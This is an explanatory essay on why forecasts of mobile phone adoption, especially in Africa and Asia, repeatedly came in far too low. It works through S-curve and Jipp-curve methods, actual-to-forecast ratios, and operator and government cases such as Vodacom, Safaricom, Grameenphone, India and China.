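# Why Forecasters Underestimated the Spread of Mobile Phones, and What That Implies for the Uptake of AI

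## Background: telephones in poor countries, and how uptake is forecast

Commercial cellular telephone service began around 1980. By November 2007 the world had about 3.3 billion mobile subscriptions, one for every two people, according to an industry estimate cited in *The Adoption of Mobile Phones in Emerging Markets* (Kalba 2008). For most of that period, forecasters expected far fewer, and some of their largest errors were for Africa and Asia, where most households had never had a telephone of any kind. Whether this history helps predict how quickly people and firms will adopt artificial intelligence depends on why the forecasts were too low.

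### The telephone around 1990

In most of Africa and much of Asia, a telephone meant a copper line from a state monopoly, and there were very few lines. Hudson's *New Communications Technologies for Development* counted 3.5 million for about 570 million Africans in the early 1990s, or 0.6 for every 100 people. Berg and Hamilton's *Institutions and Telecommunications Performance in Africa* gives a higher average of 1.8 lines per 100 people for sub-Saharan Africa in 1990, probably because it averages across countries, so the Seychelles counts as much as Nigeria. On the same measure, Latin America and the Caribbean had 7.

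Most telephone lines were in the capitals, where only a minority of people lived. According to Hudson's figures for 1992, Mozambique had 2.7 lines per 100 people in its largest city and 0.09 in the rest of the country. Burundi had 4.5 in its largest city and 0.03 elsewhere, or about one line for every 3,000 people. Four in five African villages had no telephone. Service was also unreliable, with fewer than 30 per cent of local calls going through, compared with more than 70 per cent in industrial countries.

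Poor countries in Asia were little better off. The region's low-income countries had just over 25 million lines for more than 2.5 billion people, about 1 per 100, according to a World Bank count reported by the technology news outlet Tech Monitor. In 1990, Nepal had 57,320 lines and 72,434 people waiting for one, according to the *Nepal Case Study*.

Waiting for a telephone was normal almost everywhere. The world's waiting list peaked at 47 million in 1992, according to the *World Telecommunication Development Report 1998* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Kelly (1995), in *If the telecommunications industry is so successful...*, calculated that clearing the registered backlog in the 48 least developed countries would take almost 13 years at the pace of building at the time.

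Even these lists left out much of the demand. Tarjanne (1994), then Secretary-General of the ITU, pointed out in his speech *The Missing Link: Still Missing?* that many people had never bothered to register. The lists were longer in middle-income countries than in the poorest ones, because people sign up when they think they may actually get a line. A planner who used waiting lists to measure demand would therefore have found the least demand where service was worst. In 1998 the ITU instead estimated demand from what households could afford. About 500 million households had a telephone, and it reckoned that almost 800 million would if operators offered service everywhere at sensible prices.

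Kelly, who was head of operations analysis at the ITU, blamed supply. A new line cost about $1,500 to install, and the leading operators' profits in 1993/94 came to almost exactly that much per person on the waiting list. Kelly thought the monopolies earned those profits from scarcity and had little reason to end it. That can't fully explain the shortage, since monopolies in most of the European Union had cleared their waiting lists, as Kelly granted. But African operators were slow to change. In 1998, 18 of the 24 countries in Berg and Hamilton's study still had a wholly state-owned telephone company.

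China's government, by contrast, doubled telephone investment several times over, and the number of lines rose from 17 million to almost 29 million in 1994 alone. In January 1994 Tarjanne had warned that almost 50 countries, with more than half the world's people, had less than 1 line per 100 people, and that at the growth rates of the time many of them would still be below that level in 2000. This held up well for countries, since 43 were still below the mark at the end of 1996, but not for people. China had crossed it in 1993 and India in 1994, and fewer than 800 million people lived in the countries that were left.

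### What a cellular network changed

A fixed-line company has to run a wire to each customer before that customer brings in any money. A cellular company puts up radio masts, called base stations, and everyone in the area around a mast (its cell) shares the same set of channels. Once the mast is up, adding a customer costs little more than a handset until the channels fill. Building is also faster without trenches and poles to every street. According to the notes in the ITU's *Electronic Bibliography* (1999), the new operators also had a commercial reason to hurry, since they were often private firms with competitors, and they could use the existing fixed network to link their masts.

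In the mid-1990s, wireless was often no cheaper than cable. Hills and Yeh (1996), in *Using wireless technology to provide basic telephone service in the developing world*, wrote that conventional cellular systems often needed more investment. They modelled a lighter design, with small low-power radio units a few blocks apart, for a thinly populated city district. The investment came to $430 per subscriber if a fifth of the residents subscribed, but $230 if four-fifths did, because more subscribers shared the same radio units. A planner who expected few customers would therefore find wireless expensive and build little of it.

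Expert opinion was slow to change. In 1998 the ITU still named cost as the main obstacle to cellular for first-time telephone users in developing countries. A year later, the *Executive Summary* of its report on mobile phones called the "expensive" label out of date because handset prices had fallen so far. At that point, the more than 100 developing countries outside the developing world's four largest markets had 9 per cent of all mobile subscribers.

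### Counting phones and counting people

A *subscription*, or connection, is one active SIM card or phone account (the SIM is the chip card that identifies the account to the network). A *unique subscriber* is one person with at least one subscription. Operators mostly report subscriptions, which can outnumber unique subscribers because one person may hold several SIM cards. The count also depends on when operators close idle accounts. Kalba notes that some let a prepaid account run for more than a year, while others cut it off after 60 or 90 days. However, Hosman and Fife, writing about Africa, warn that the subscription count understates the number of users where people share handsets.

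*Penetration* is the number of subscriptions, or in some sources users, per 100 inhabitants. It can exceed 100 when it counts subscriptions, as in Lithuania, where it was 127 in 2005. The industry calls fixed-line penetration "teledensity".

With *prepaid* service, customers buy airtime in advance, in small amounts, with no contract or credit check. Kalba traces it to a northern province of Mexico in 1992. By 2000, four out of five mobile subscribers in Africa used it, according to the ITU (2001). *ARPU*, average revenue per user, is normally measured per month. Around 2006 it was below $5 in Bangladesh, Pakistan and the Philippines and above $50 in Japan, Switzerland and the United States. An operator that decides customers below, say, $20 a month aren't worth serving also sets the size of its market.

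*Leapfrogging* means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one, here mobile networks without fixed lines. Cambodia was an early case. Kelly reported in 1995 that it already had more mobile phones than fixed ones. Kalba found that across some fifty African countries in 2005, those with more fixed lines also tended to have more mobiles, with a correlation of about 0.7, although "leapfrogging" can suggest that mobiles did best where fixed lines were fewest.

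### The S-curve

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population over time. A graph of total adopters by year is usually S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, while few people own the technology or know anyone who does. It is fastest in the middle, then slows as the curve nears its *ceiling*, or market potential, the level at which it flattens out.

Telephone planners were working this way by 1963, when *Probable evolution of telephony* treated the telephone densities of many countries as points on one shared curve, with each country some number of years ahead of or behind the others. The curve rose slowly at first: by the ITU's averages, a country took 21 years to get from 1 fixed line per 100 people to 10, and about 50 years to reach 50. A forecaster who placed a typical African country at the start of this curve in 1990 therefore had good reason to expect fewer than 10 lines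 per 100 people there in 2010. The ITU, however, thought it virtually impossible to predict how fast density would grow in a country that had not yet reached 1 line per 100.

The ceiling is the hard part to estimate, because S-curves with very different ceilings look alike in their early years. A market that will level off at 5 phones per 100 people and one that will level off at 80 can both double annually from a tiny base. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than early sales figures.

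In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the American sociologist Everett Rogers grouped adopters by how early they adopt. The first 2.5 per cent are the innovators, who can afford to lose money and have contacts outside their own community. The next 13.5 per cent are the early adopters, whose neighbours ask them for advice. After them come an early majority and a late majority of 34 per cent each, and Rogers called the last 16 per cent laggards. These percentages are a convention, because Rogers assumed that adoption times form a bell curve and divided it at set distances from the average. They are also percentages of the people who eventually adopt, so applying them requires an estimate of the ceiling. The businesspeople who carried mobile phones in Bangkok or Nairobi in the early 1990s might have been the first 2.5 per cent of a mass market or nearly all of a small one, and a forecaster could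 not tell which by counting them.

### Planning telephones by income

Income offered a way to fill that gap. In 1963 A. Jipp published a statistical study showing that a country's telephone density was closely correlated with its national product. According to *Tietoliikenne, tietoliikennepalvelut ja kehitys* (Nykänen, 1988), a Finnish review of the research, Jipp recommended that countries with fewer telephones than their income predicted invest more in them. The ITU set up a working group on telephones and the economy a year after Jipp's study. In 1976 two Canadian researchers, Bebee and Gilling, used a similar curve to sort 29 countries into those that should put telephones first and those that should focus on other things.

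The relation became known as the Jipp curve. Kelly's *Redrawing the Jipp Curve for Africa* (The Acacia Atlas, 2005) put its worldwide slope at 2.4 more telephones per 100 people for each extra $1,000 of GDP per head. By that slope, a hypothetical country with 20 million people and an income of $400 a head would have about 1 line per 100 people. That is about 200,000 lines in all, roughly as many as a rich European city of 400,000 people had in the 1980s. An equipment maker or a bank would see a very small market in that figure.

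Jipp's data counted the lines that telephone companies had installed. In a country where people waited years for a line, that count measured what the monopoly had built, so a forecaster who treated it as demand projected the shortage into the future. Jipp had used the relation to argue for more investment, but as a forecast it acted more like a cap on expected growth. The relation also fits less well in poorer countries, as Kelly notes.

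Income still mattered. Across 25 emerging markets in 2006, Kalba found a correlation of 0.715 between GDP per head and mobile penetration. But the number of phones at a given income had risen. Kelly's slope gives 24 telephones per 100 people at $10,000 a head, while Algeria, Colombia and South Africa, all below that income, had passed 60 mobile subscriptions per 100. A rule like Jipp's can therefore rank countries correctly and still give figures several times too low for each of them.

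### Who makes the forecast, and how to score it

An operator writes its business plan for lenders and shareholders. If it misses the plan, it may break the terms of a loan, and its managers may lose their jobs. If it beats the plan, lenders and shareholders are pleased, and it can usually add masts as more customers sign up. Operators therefore have an incentive to plan cautiously, so a plan that proved too low is weak evidence that anyone misjudged the market. The incentive can reverse when several firms compete for a licence and each wants to promise the regulator a large network.

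Analysts at consultancies, banks and trade bodies sell or give their projections to people who hope the industry will grow. Their projections should therefore tend to be too high, which makes an underestimate more telling than an overestimate. In 2001 the ITU published a projection based on data from the GSM Association, the trade body for the main digital mobile standard. It showed Africa growing from about 15 million mobile subscribers in 2000 to 98 million in 2005, and the ITU introduced it with the word "incredibly".

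The third kind of forecast is a curve fitted to past data using a formula. No one's bonus depends on the formula, but the forecaster still chooses the ceiling and which years to fit, and a curve fitted to a period of shortage will have the shortage built into it.

Government targets reflect what officials want, and officials may set them low to announce success or high to attract money. In 1984 an international commission under Sir Donald Maitland hoped to bring virtually everyone within easy reach of a telephone by early in the next century. Planners widely took that to mean 1 line per 100 people by 2000, and Hudson cites an estimate that Africa would need another 4 million lines, costing $6 billion, to get there. Sub-Saharan Africa did reach 1 telephone per 100 people in 2000, even without South Africa, but only 0.75 per 100 were fixed lines and the rest were mobile phones.

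The *actual-to-forecast ratio* works as a score for all four kinds. It is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. If an operator expects 2 million subscriptions after five years and gets 5 million, the ratio is 2.5; if it gets 1 million, the ratio is 0.5. The forecast and the outcome have to count the same thing. If the forecast was for 2 million people, and 4 million people hold the 5 million subscriptions, the ratio is 2. The length of the forecast also matters, because errors in the growth rate compound. If the forecast is 30 per cent growth a year and actual growth is 56 per cent, the ratio is about 2.5 after five years and about 6 after ten.

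## The first misses, 1980 to 1996

The most quoted mobile phone forecast was too low by a factor of about 120. In the usual account, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, to expect only 900,000 cellular phones by 2000, and AT&T dropped the business. The United States had 109.5 million subscriptions at the end of 2000, according to the ITU's *Cellular subscribers* (2001).

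### The 900,000 forecast

Accounts of McKinsey's forecast differ. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey made it in 1980, and it covered the United States. According to So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), a newsletter item that cites McKinsey's website, the same figure of 900,000 was for the worldwide market.

Other accounts attribute the forecast to AT&T and don't mention McKinsey. In the mid-1990s the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia attributed it to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and called it a rare case of people underestimating a new technology. According to a company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 in projections that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). *The Development of Cellular Phones* also attributes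 the forecast to AT&T but dates it to 1983.

The story was in print by August 1993, when AT&T agreed to buy McCaw's company, by then the largest cellular operator in the country. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* attributed the figure of 900,000 subscribers nationwide to "a consultant's study" from the early 1980s, but didn't name the consultant.

The figure almost certainly covered only the United States, and the worldwide version looks like a later mistake. It is less clear who produced the figure. The accounts may all be partly right, since a consultant could have written the study and AT&T could then have put the numbers in its filing. McKinsey may well have been that consultant, but the accounts that name it are late and do not quote the study.

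It's also doubtful that the forecast made AT&T leave cellular. In 1979 the company told a congressional subcommittee that it would build cellular systems covering 70 cities within five years (Davis, *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*). It lost those systems through the antitrust settlement of January 1982, in which it gave up its local telephone companies. Gregson's *Breaking Ma Bell* collects rival explanations from people who were there. Some thought AT&T believed the low forecasts, and others thought it wanted to keep cellular but expected the government to refuse. Michael Altschul, a government lawyer on the case, recalled that the settlement didn't mention cellular at all. When a reporter asked about it at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred and then answered that it would go to the local companies. Low expectations probably made that decision easier, but nothing in these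 recollections ties it to one report.

### American forecasts in the 1980s

AT&T had also measured demand directly. In January 1979 it began a trial in Chicago to find out which kinds of business would subscribe and how demand changed with price. In one phase, 2,000 real customers used the service. According to Davis, the trial led the industry to a conventional estimate of 2 per cent of the population. That was about 4.6 million Americans, five times the famous figure.

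AT&T's Chicago trial mostly tested a telephone for cars. The company saw cellular as a better service for moving vehicles, according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025), and most cellular phones were still car phones until the mid-1990s. The 2 per cent may have been a fair estimate of how many people would pay for a car phone. It couldn't include people who would want a cheap pocket phone, because nobody could offer them one.

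Forecasts in the press were in the same range. In *Mobile phones*, published in *Fortune* in August 1984, Leinster expected nearly a million American subscribers by 1990, even if prices stayed the same. A car phone then cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable phone cost more than $4,000. Earlier that year Donald Porter, marketing director of the operator Telephone and Data Systems, had forecast more than 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. That seemed boastful when fewer than 50,000 people had signed up, according to RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008). The United States passed 1 million subscribers in 1987, and by 2000 it had about 55 times as many as Porter had forecast.

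Leinster also reported an estimate that calls would bring in $4 billion a year by about 1994. According to Sheth and Sisodia, the market then had 20 million subscribers paying about $70 a month, or roughly $17 billion a year. The revenue forecast was about four times too low, a much smaller miss than those for 2000.

Over short periods, operators forecast quite well. Davis reports a 1986 survey of 27 new systems, which had 14 per cent more subscribers after six months than their owners had planned. In the markets ranked 11th to 20th by size, systems averaged 3 per cent fewer subscribers than planned. By about 1987 some analysts expected at least 4 per cent of the population to subscribe within five years. They were about right, since the 12 million subscribers in August 1993 were a little under 5 per cent of Americans.

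Forecasters then underestimated growth again. In 1993 they were joking about the early forecasts while predicting 25 million American subscribers by 1997, according to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999). The market reached that number in 1995.

### Forecasts for Europe and the world

In March 1996 Tim Kelly of the ITU gave a paper at a telecommunications forecasting conference in Hong Kong. *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly 1996) had an introduction headed "A decade of getting it wrong" and compared trade press forecasts from 1991 and 1992 with what had happened since.

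| Forecast made in 1991/92 | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome known by early 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM subscribers in Europe by 1995 | BIS Strategic Decisions | 1.9 million | More than 7 million by mid-1995 |
| Cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | EMCI | 11.5 million | More than 19 million by mid-1995 |
| | ETCO | 16 million | |
| | PA Consulting | 20 million | |
| Cellular subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Motorola | 100 million | Probably more than 75 million by end of 1995 |
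| Growth of the cellular market | Economic Services | 15 per cent a year | 48.8 per cent a year, 1991 to 1995 |

For GSM, the ratio was already at least 3.7. The growth forecast was worse than it looks, because a market growing at 15 per cent a year grows 1.7-fold in four years, while one growing at 48.8 per cent grows 4.9-fold.

The forecasts for 2000 still had almost five years to run. Europe ended 2000 with 291.9 million subscriptions, about 25, 18 and 15 times the three European forecasts. The ITU counts Russia and Turkey as part of Europe, which the forecasters may not have done, but excluding them changes the ratios little. Germany alone had 48 million subscriptions, more than twice the highest forecast for the whole continent.

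Kelly also listed five newer forecasts, all from 1995, and asked how to judge them. The actual number of mobile subscribers was 739.7 million, according to the ITU's 2001 count.

| Forecaster (1995) | Worldwide forecast for 2000 | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 3.7 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 3.0 |
| ITU | 260 million | 2.8 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 2.5 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 2.1 |

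(MTA-EMCI left out PCS, a newer kind of digital service that the ITU's total includes, so its ratio is a little too high.)

Motorola appears in both lists. It doubled its forecast between 1991/92 and 1995, and its ratio halved from 7.4 to 3.7. But the second forecast looked only five or six years ahead, compared with eight or nine for the first, and in both cases the market outgrew the forecast by roughly 25 to 30 per cent a year. Motorola had raised its forecast to reflect the larger market but still underestimated growth by about as much as before.

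The other forecasts had the same problem, though less severely. Kelly calculated that the five forecasts implied growth of 24 to 36 per cent a year, although the market had grown by almost 49 per cent a year over the previous four years. It then grew by 52 per cent a year to 2000. The starting point was also too low, as Kelly thought there were just under 80 million subscribers at the end of 1995 and the ITU later counted 90.7 million.

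Ericsson and Motorola sold network equipment and handsets, yet their forecasts were still too low, so deliberate caution is a poor explanation for their errors. Kelly noted that low forecasts had led to shortages of network capacity, handsets and SIM cards, but that most operators had easily met their business plans.

### The double peak

Forecasters expected a slowdown partly because S-curves always have one. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate depends on how much of the market is left:

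growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of subscribers, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate falls linearly as N rises and reaches zero at K, so a forecaster can estimate the ceiling from a slowdown. Suppose a market grows by 50 per cent a year when it has 2 million subscribers and by 40 per cent when it has 4 million. Growth is falling by 5 percentage points for each extra million, so it will reach zero at 12 million.

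Growth in the United States mobile market fell to 32 per cent in 1992 and rebounded to 46 per cent in 1993, according to Sheth and Sisodia. Kelly found the same "double peak" in almost every country, though at different times, and considered it one of the main reasons many forecasts only two years old were already useless.

In the example, suppose growth returns to 50 per cent when the market reaches 6 million, instead of the 30 per cent the curve predicted. No values of r and K can fit all three points, because the formula only allows the growth rate to fall. The best straight line through them is flat, which means growth of about 47 per cent a year for ever. Refitting the curve after the rebound therefore changes the forecast from a ceiling of 12 million, estimated during the dip, to no ceiling.

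A forecaster could add a second S-curve to the first for the new wave of customers. But there are no data for estimating the wave's size until it starts, and the forecaster has to know from some other source that it's coming.

The second peak had a different cause in each country. In Hong Kong, operators had run short of radio spectrum and network capacity, and growth returned when those limits eased. The second peak came with the change to digital in New Zealand, with new operators and lower prices in the Philippines, and with sales to households in Japan. In Hong Kong, at least, a shortage of supply had looked on a graph like a market filling up. The planners who treated fixed-line counts as a measure of demand had made a similar mistake.

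### Digital networks and fixed lines

Early networks were analogue, sending the voice as a continuous radio wave. Digital networks turn it into a stream of bits and fit more calls into the same spectrum. The changeover meant forecasters had to predict competition between technologies, which Kelly thought harder than predicting competition between companies, because the best standard on paper may not be the cheapest or the first on sale. Italy and Germany, for example, had each built networks to its own standard, which sold poorly abroad, so manufacturers never made enough equipment to bring costs down. Both markets took off only after they adopted international standards.

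Kelly also suspected that digital would spread slowly in countries that already had many users on good analogue networks, such as Britain and Australia. Those networks were a small obstacle at most, since by 2000 more than 99 per cent of subscriptions in both countries were digital.

Forecasters also had difficulty judging how far mobile phones would replace what people already had. In Hong Kong and China, many people used pagers with public telephones as a cheap alternative to a mobile. The main question for investors was whether mobiles would mostly take customers from fixed lines, in which case the number of fixed lines would set a rough limit on the market.

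Kelly looked for an answer in the five Nordic countries, where mobile penetration was highest. Between 1988 and 1992 the number of new fixed connections there fell from 378,000 to 125,000 a year, while the number of new mobile subscribers rose from 161,000 to 249,000. Kelly read this as marked substitution of mobile phones for fixed lines, but even if all 88,000 extra mobile subscribers had replaced a fixed line, that would account for only about a third of the fall. After 1992 both fixed and mobile telephony grew, and the number of new mobile subscribers doubled from one year to the next. Kelly concluded that mobile had a much larger potential market than fixed lines.

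*Competitive Impacts of Wireless and Cable Voice Services* (Vanston and Rogers, 1995) explicitly assumed that the number of mobile subscribers in the United States would level off at about the number of fixed lines. An S-curve with that ceiling gave 100 million subscribers by the end of 2001. A second forecast, in which prices fell only as slowly as they had before, gave about 65 million. Vanston and Rogers preferred the higher forecast, partly because analysts had "consistently underestimated cellular demand". This correction for past errors was in the right direction, but the market still passed 100 million a year earlier than they had forecast. They missed by much less than the five worldwide forecasts made in 1995.

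### Asia in 1995

The second wave was strongest in Asia. The Asia-Pacific region had 10 per cent of the world's cellular users in 1988 and 20 per cent, or 11.3 million, at the end of 1994. By Kelly's figures, Japan's total rose from 4.3 million to just over 8 million in 1995, and the Philippines' rose from 202,000 to 484,000. China added more than a million users in six months, and Thailand passed a million in the middle of the year. At that point the former Soviet Union and Central and Eastern Europe together had fewer than half a million, despite having far more fixed lines per person.

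Kelly's main explanation was competition. After comparing 26 economies that had offered cellular service since at least 1987, Kelly judged it the best way to promote growth. Japan had split off the mobile business of its main telephone company, NTT, freed the sale of handsets in April 1994 and let new operators in. In the Philippines, which had five operators, the monthly charge for a mobile, including 20 minutes of calls, was less than half the cost of a fixed telephone. Low import duties on handsets and tariffs for people who made few calls also helped in several countries.

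Price clearly mattered, but low prices can't have been enough by themselves. A three-minute mobile call cost less than 20 US cents in Indonesia, compared with more than $1.50 for a digital call in Europe, yet Kelly gave Indonesia as an example of a country where the boom had not arrived.

Indonesia went from 211,000 mobile subscriptions in 1995 to 3.7 million in 2000, growing by 77 per cent a year, and China reached 85 million. Thailand, where the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, grew by only 19 per cent a year and had 3.1 million subscriptions in 2000. That was about 0.17 times the roughly 18 million that a forecaster would have projected from Thailand's growth rate in the second half of 1995.

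## What operators and governments in Africa and Asia planned for, 1993 to 2003

The worldwide forecasts of the mid-1990s came mostly from companies that sold equipment or advice. Operators in South Africa, Kenya and Bangladesh made their own forecasts, as did the planning ministries in India and China. The operators' forecasts affected how much money each company raised and how many base stations it ordered.

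### Vodacom in South Africa

Vodacom won its licence in September 1993 and opened for business on 1 June 1994. It connected 10,000 customers on the first day and 100,000 in five months, according to its annual report (Vodacom, 2004). By 30 June 1995, thirteen months after opening, it had more than 250,000. Joan Joffe, who ran its marketing, said the company had expected to take ten years to reach that number (Karras, *The Bill Gates of mobile telephony*, 1995).

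At the end of March 2004, just under ten years on, the group had 11.2 million customers. The 9.7 million in South Africa (86.7 per cent) were 39 times the number planned.

Joffe credited prepaid service for much of this growth, but it can't explain the original underestimate. Vodacom launched Vodago, its prepaid service, in late 1996, about a year and a half after it had passed its ten-year figure. The first 100,000 customers had all signed contracts, so Vodacom had underestimated demand even among people who could pass a credit check.

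Vodacom's next published forecast was much more accurate. In October 2000, when it had 4 million customers, the company expected to reach 10 million in 2005, according to a press release (Vodacom, 2000). That required growth of 20 per cent a year, and Vodacom reached 10 million in 2004.

### Safaricom in Kenya

Safaricom began as the mobile arm of Kenya's state telephone company. The British operator Vodafone bought a stake in 2000 and sent Michael Joseph, a South African engineer, to run it. He found a congested network with about 20,000 customers and relaunched it that October.

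Accounts of what Safaricom expected differ. In Gabel's interview *Kenya* (2008), Joseph said the business plan had predicted "400,000 customers in five years – maybe". Three months earlier, The Economist's *Michael Joseph of Safaricom highlights the promise—and peril—of doing business in Africa* (2008) had given 400,000 as the level at which Vodafone's bosses thought the whole Kenyan market would top out. For the company's twentieth anniversary, Joseph recalled a figure of about 350,000 in five years, according to Nation's *How a 'corporate miracle' grew from a city apartment*. Nation's *He built Sh250bn empire from scratch* had earlier reported an estimate that only 50,000 people could afford a mobile phone.

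Safaricom's own statement of September 2005 described a more optimistic target. The company said that at its relaunch it had hoped to sign up its three millionth subscriber in 2020, according to NextBillion's *Safaricom Subscribers Hit 3 Million* (2005).

A plan for 400,000 customers in 2005 is consistent with a hope of 3 million in 2020. Safaricom would have needed to grow by about 14 per cent a year in between, which a planner might assume if they expected to sell quickly to the well-off and then wait for incomes to rise. The 2005 statement doesn't fit The Economist's version, in which the market stops at 400,000. The magazine may have turned a five-year figure into a ceiling, or Vodafone's head office may have been more pessimistic than its managers in Nairobi. The five-year version has better support, since Joseph gave nearly the same number twice, about twelve years apart.

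Safaricom reached 3 million active subscribers in September 2005, a month before the five years were up. That was 7.5 times the plan and 15 years ahead of the longer-term hope. If the 400,000 was meant as a ceiling for the whole market, the forecast was even further off. Safaricom had 10.2 million subscribers and 84 per cent of the market in March 2008, according to its *Financial Results 2008* (2008), which implies that Kenya had about 12 million subscribers, 30 times the supposed ceiling.

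### What the low plans cost

Vodafone initially put $20 million into Safaricom. Joseph told Gabel that a switch, the exchange that routes calls, cost $5 million and a base station $200,000. The $20 million would therefore have covered one switch and 75 base stations, with nothing left for salaries or shops. Safaricom's rival Kencell spent $100 million on a new network, according to Business Today's *How Michael Joseph Built Safaricom's Ferocious Cash-Minting Network*.

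Safaricom ran through its money quickly and then had trouble borrowing more. Joseph said investors couldn't see how mobile phones would succeed on so poor a continent. Of Safaricom's two shareholders, Telkom Kenya was unable to borrow, and Vodafone wouldn't commit much while the prospects looked uncertain. As a result, the network became so congested on Fridays that some callers waited until late at night to get through. The low forecast was only part of the problem, because the fall in technology shares in 2001 also made it harder for telephone companies everywhere to raise money.

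Safaricom's investment caught up once it had the customers. By March 2008 it had spent 88.8 billion shillings on its network, roughly $1.4 billion at the 2007 exchange rate and about 70 times its starting capital. It had overtaken Kencell by mid-2001, with a fraction of the money, by selling prepaid service to ordinary Kenyans while Kencell pursued businesses. Safaricom's low plan probably hurt the quality of service more than the number of subscribers.

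Vodacom's mistake cost it less. According to MyBroadband's *Vodacom coverage* (2014), it had planned to install 500 base stations, covering the main highways. When customers signed up faster than expected, it began putting up two a day, a rate that would complete the planned network in about eight months. Alan Knott-Craig, who ran the company, said it could scarcely keep up and initially spent 250 million rand more than expected. Vodacom's owners, who included South Africa's state telephone company, Vodafone and the Rembrandt group, could cover the extra spending.

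### Grameenphone and its lenders in Bangladesh

The evidence from Bangladesh is stronger, because lenders wrote the forecasts down before anyone knew the outcome. Grameenphone, a joint venture between the Norwegian telephone company Telenor and an affiliate of the microcredit lender Grameen Bank, began service in March 1997. The Asian Development Bank's *Bangladesh* (2013), an evaluation of two loans to the company, compared the forecasts in the 1998 and 2004 loan papers with the results.

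The company started badly, ending 1998 with 30,000 subscribers against a forecast of 55,000. It had also recruited only 179 villagers, instead of 1,429, to buy a handset on instalments and sell calls to their neighbours.

Grameenphone then became more cautious. The Asian Development Bank and two other lenders had each approved $30 million, but the company adopted a more conservative business plan with a slower rollout and asked to borrow only $50 million in total. By the end of 2001 it had 471,000 subscribers, nearly twice the 247,000 in the 1998 forecast that it had considered too ambitious. It needed more capacity soon after cutting its borrowing by $40 million.

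In January 2004 the bank approved a second loan, for expansion. The new forecast was that Grameenphone would have 1.5 million subscribers at the end of that year and 2.6 million at the end of 2008. It had 2.4 million at the end of 2004 and 21 million at the end of 2008, 8.2 times the forecast for that year.

The forecast assumed that growth would slow to 14 per cent a year from 2004 to 2008, but it stayed at 72 per cent, the same rate as between 2001 and 2004. The worldwide forecasts that Kelly compared in 1996 had also assumed a slowdown that did not come.

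They were right that new customers would spend less. They expected yearly revenue per subscriber to fall by half between 2004 and 2008, to about 5,100 taka, but it fell to about 2,900. They also expected total revenue to shrink, but it tripled, reaching 4.7 times the forecast, because there were so many more subscribers.

### Indian targets and the official counts

In 1999, India had just over a million mobile subscribers. The Department of Telecommunications' *New Telecom Policy, 1999* (1999) aimed for a teledensity, counting fixed and mobile phones together, of 7 per 100 people by 2005 and 15 by 2010, with rural areas rising from 0.4 to 4. In August 2001, when teledensity was 3.65, a minister told the lower house of parliament to expect 7.5 by 2005 and 17.8 by 2010, according to Lok Sabha's *New Telecom Policy* (2001).

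*11th Five Year Plan*, from India's Department of Telecommunications, set the next target at 9.91 phones per 100 people by March 2007, which meant about 65 million new connections. Despite its title, the document is the telecommunications chapter of the Tenth Plan, for 2002 to 2007. The plan's working group had proposed 11.5 per 100, or nearly 82 million connections. The planners thought this was too high, given recent growth, the funds available and the intentions of the two state telephone companies, and called 9.91 "more realistic".

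By December 2005 India had 47.7 million fixed and 78.1 million mobile phones, according to the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2005-2006*. It had added almost 81 million since March 2002. With fifteen months of the plan left, it was far past the official target and within a million of the higher target that the planners had rejected.

The planners could have foreseen this from their own tables. Mobile phones were only 14 per cent of India's telephones in March 2002, but their number had grown by 80 per cent a year over the previous five years, compared with 22 per cent for fixed lines. At that rate there would have been about 120 million mobiles by March 2007, more than the 110 million phones of all kinds that the target implied. The plan expected mobile to keep growing faster than fixed lines, but its target left little room for it to do so.

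The 2010 target was much further off. India had 64 phones per 100 people that year, 4.3 times the target, according to figures in the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's *Telecom Sector in India* (2012). This overstates the miss somewhat, because the regulator counted every SIM card registered on a network. The publication cites a 2010 newspaper report that only 70 per cent of mobile subscriptions were active. Counting only those would give about 46 phones per 100 people, still three times the target.

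Mobile phones accounted for all of the excess. In September 2010, 688 million of India's 723 million telephone connections were wireless, according to Lok Sabha's *New Cellular Services* (2010). The 36 million fixed lines came to about 3 per 100 people. The target of 15 per 100 was very ambitious for fixed lines but very cautious for mobile phones, and in 1999 officials did not have to specify which of the two they were forecasting.

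Indian forecasts in the 1990s were also sometimes far too high. The 1999 policy reported that most private cellular projects were in trouble. Operators had won their licences in competitive bidding, their revenues had fallen "far short of the projections", and they couldn't raise the money to finish their networks. Private fixed-line companies did worse, providing 590,000 of the 5.2 million lines the government had wanted from them between 1997 and 2002, partly because of licence fees that the Tenth Plan called unrealistically high.

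### Chinese plans

Since the early 1980s, China's planners had been setting telephone targets that proved too low. Lu (2000), in *China's Telecommunications Infrastructure Buildup*, compared three five-year plans with their results. Urban exchange capacity was 25 per cent above plan in 1985, 30 per cent above in 1990 and three times the planned figure in 1995. Lu concluded that growth had repeatedly "turned government blueprints into poor forecasts". However, officials may have meant the targets as minimums.

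The mobile targets fit the pattern. In August 1998 China Telecom, the dominant state operator, had 20 million mobile customers and planned for 40 million by the end of 2000, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom Touts 20M Subs; Monopoly Under Fire*. IT World Canada reported a count of 85.3 million subscriptions in China at the end of 2000. That total includes China Telecom's competitors, so the company had at most 2.1 times as many subscriptions as planned. The plan would have been right only if competitors had more than half the market.

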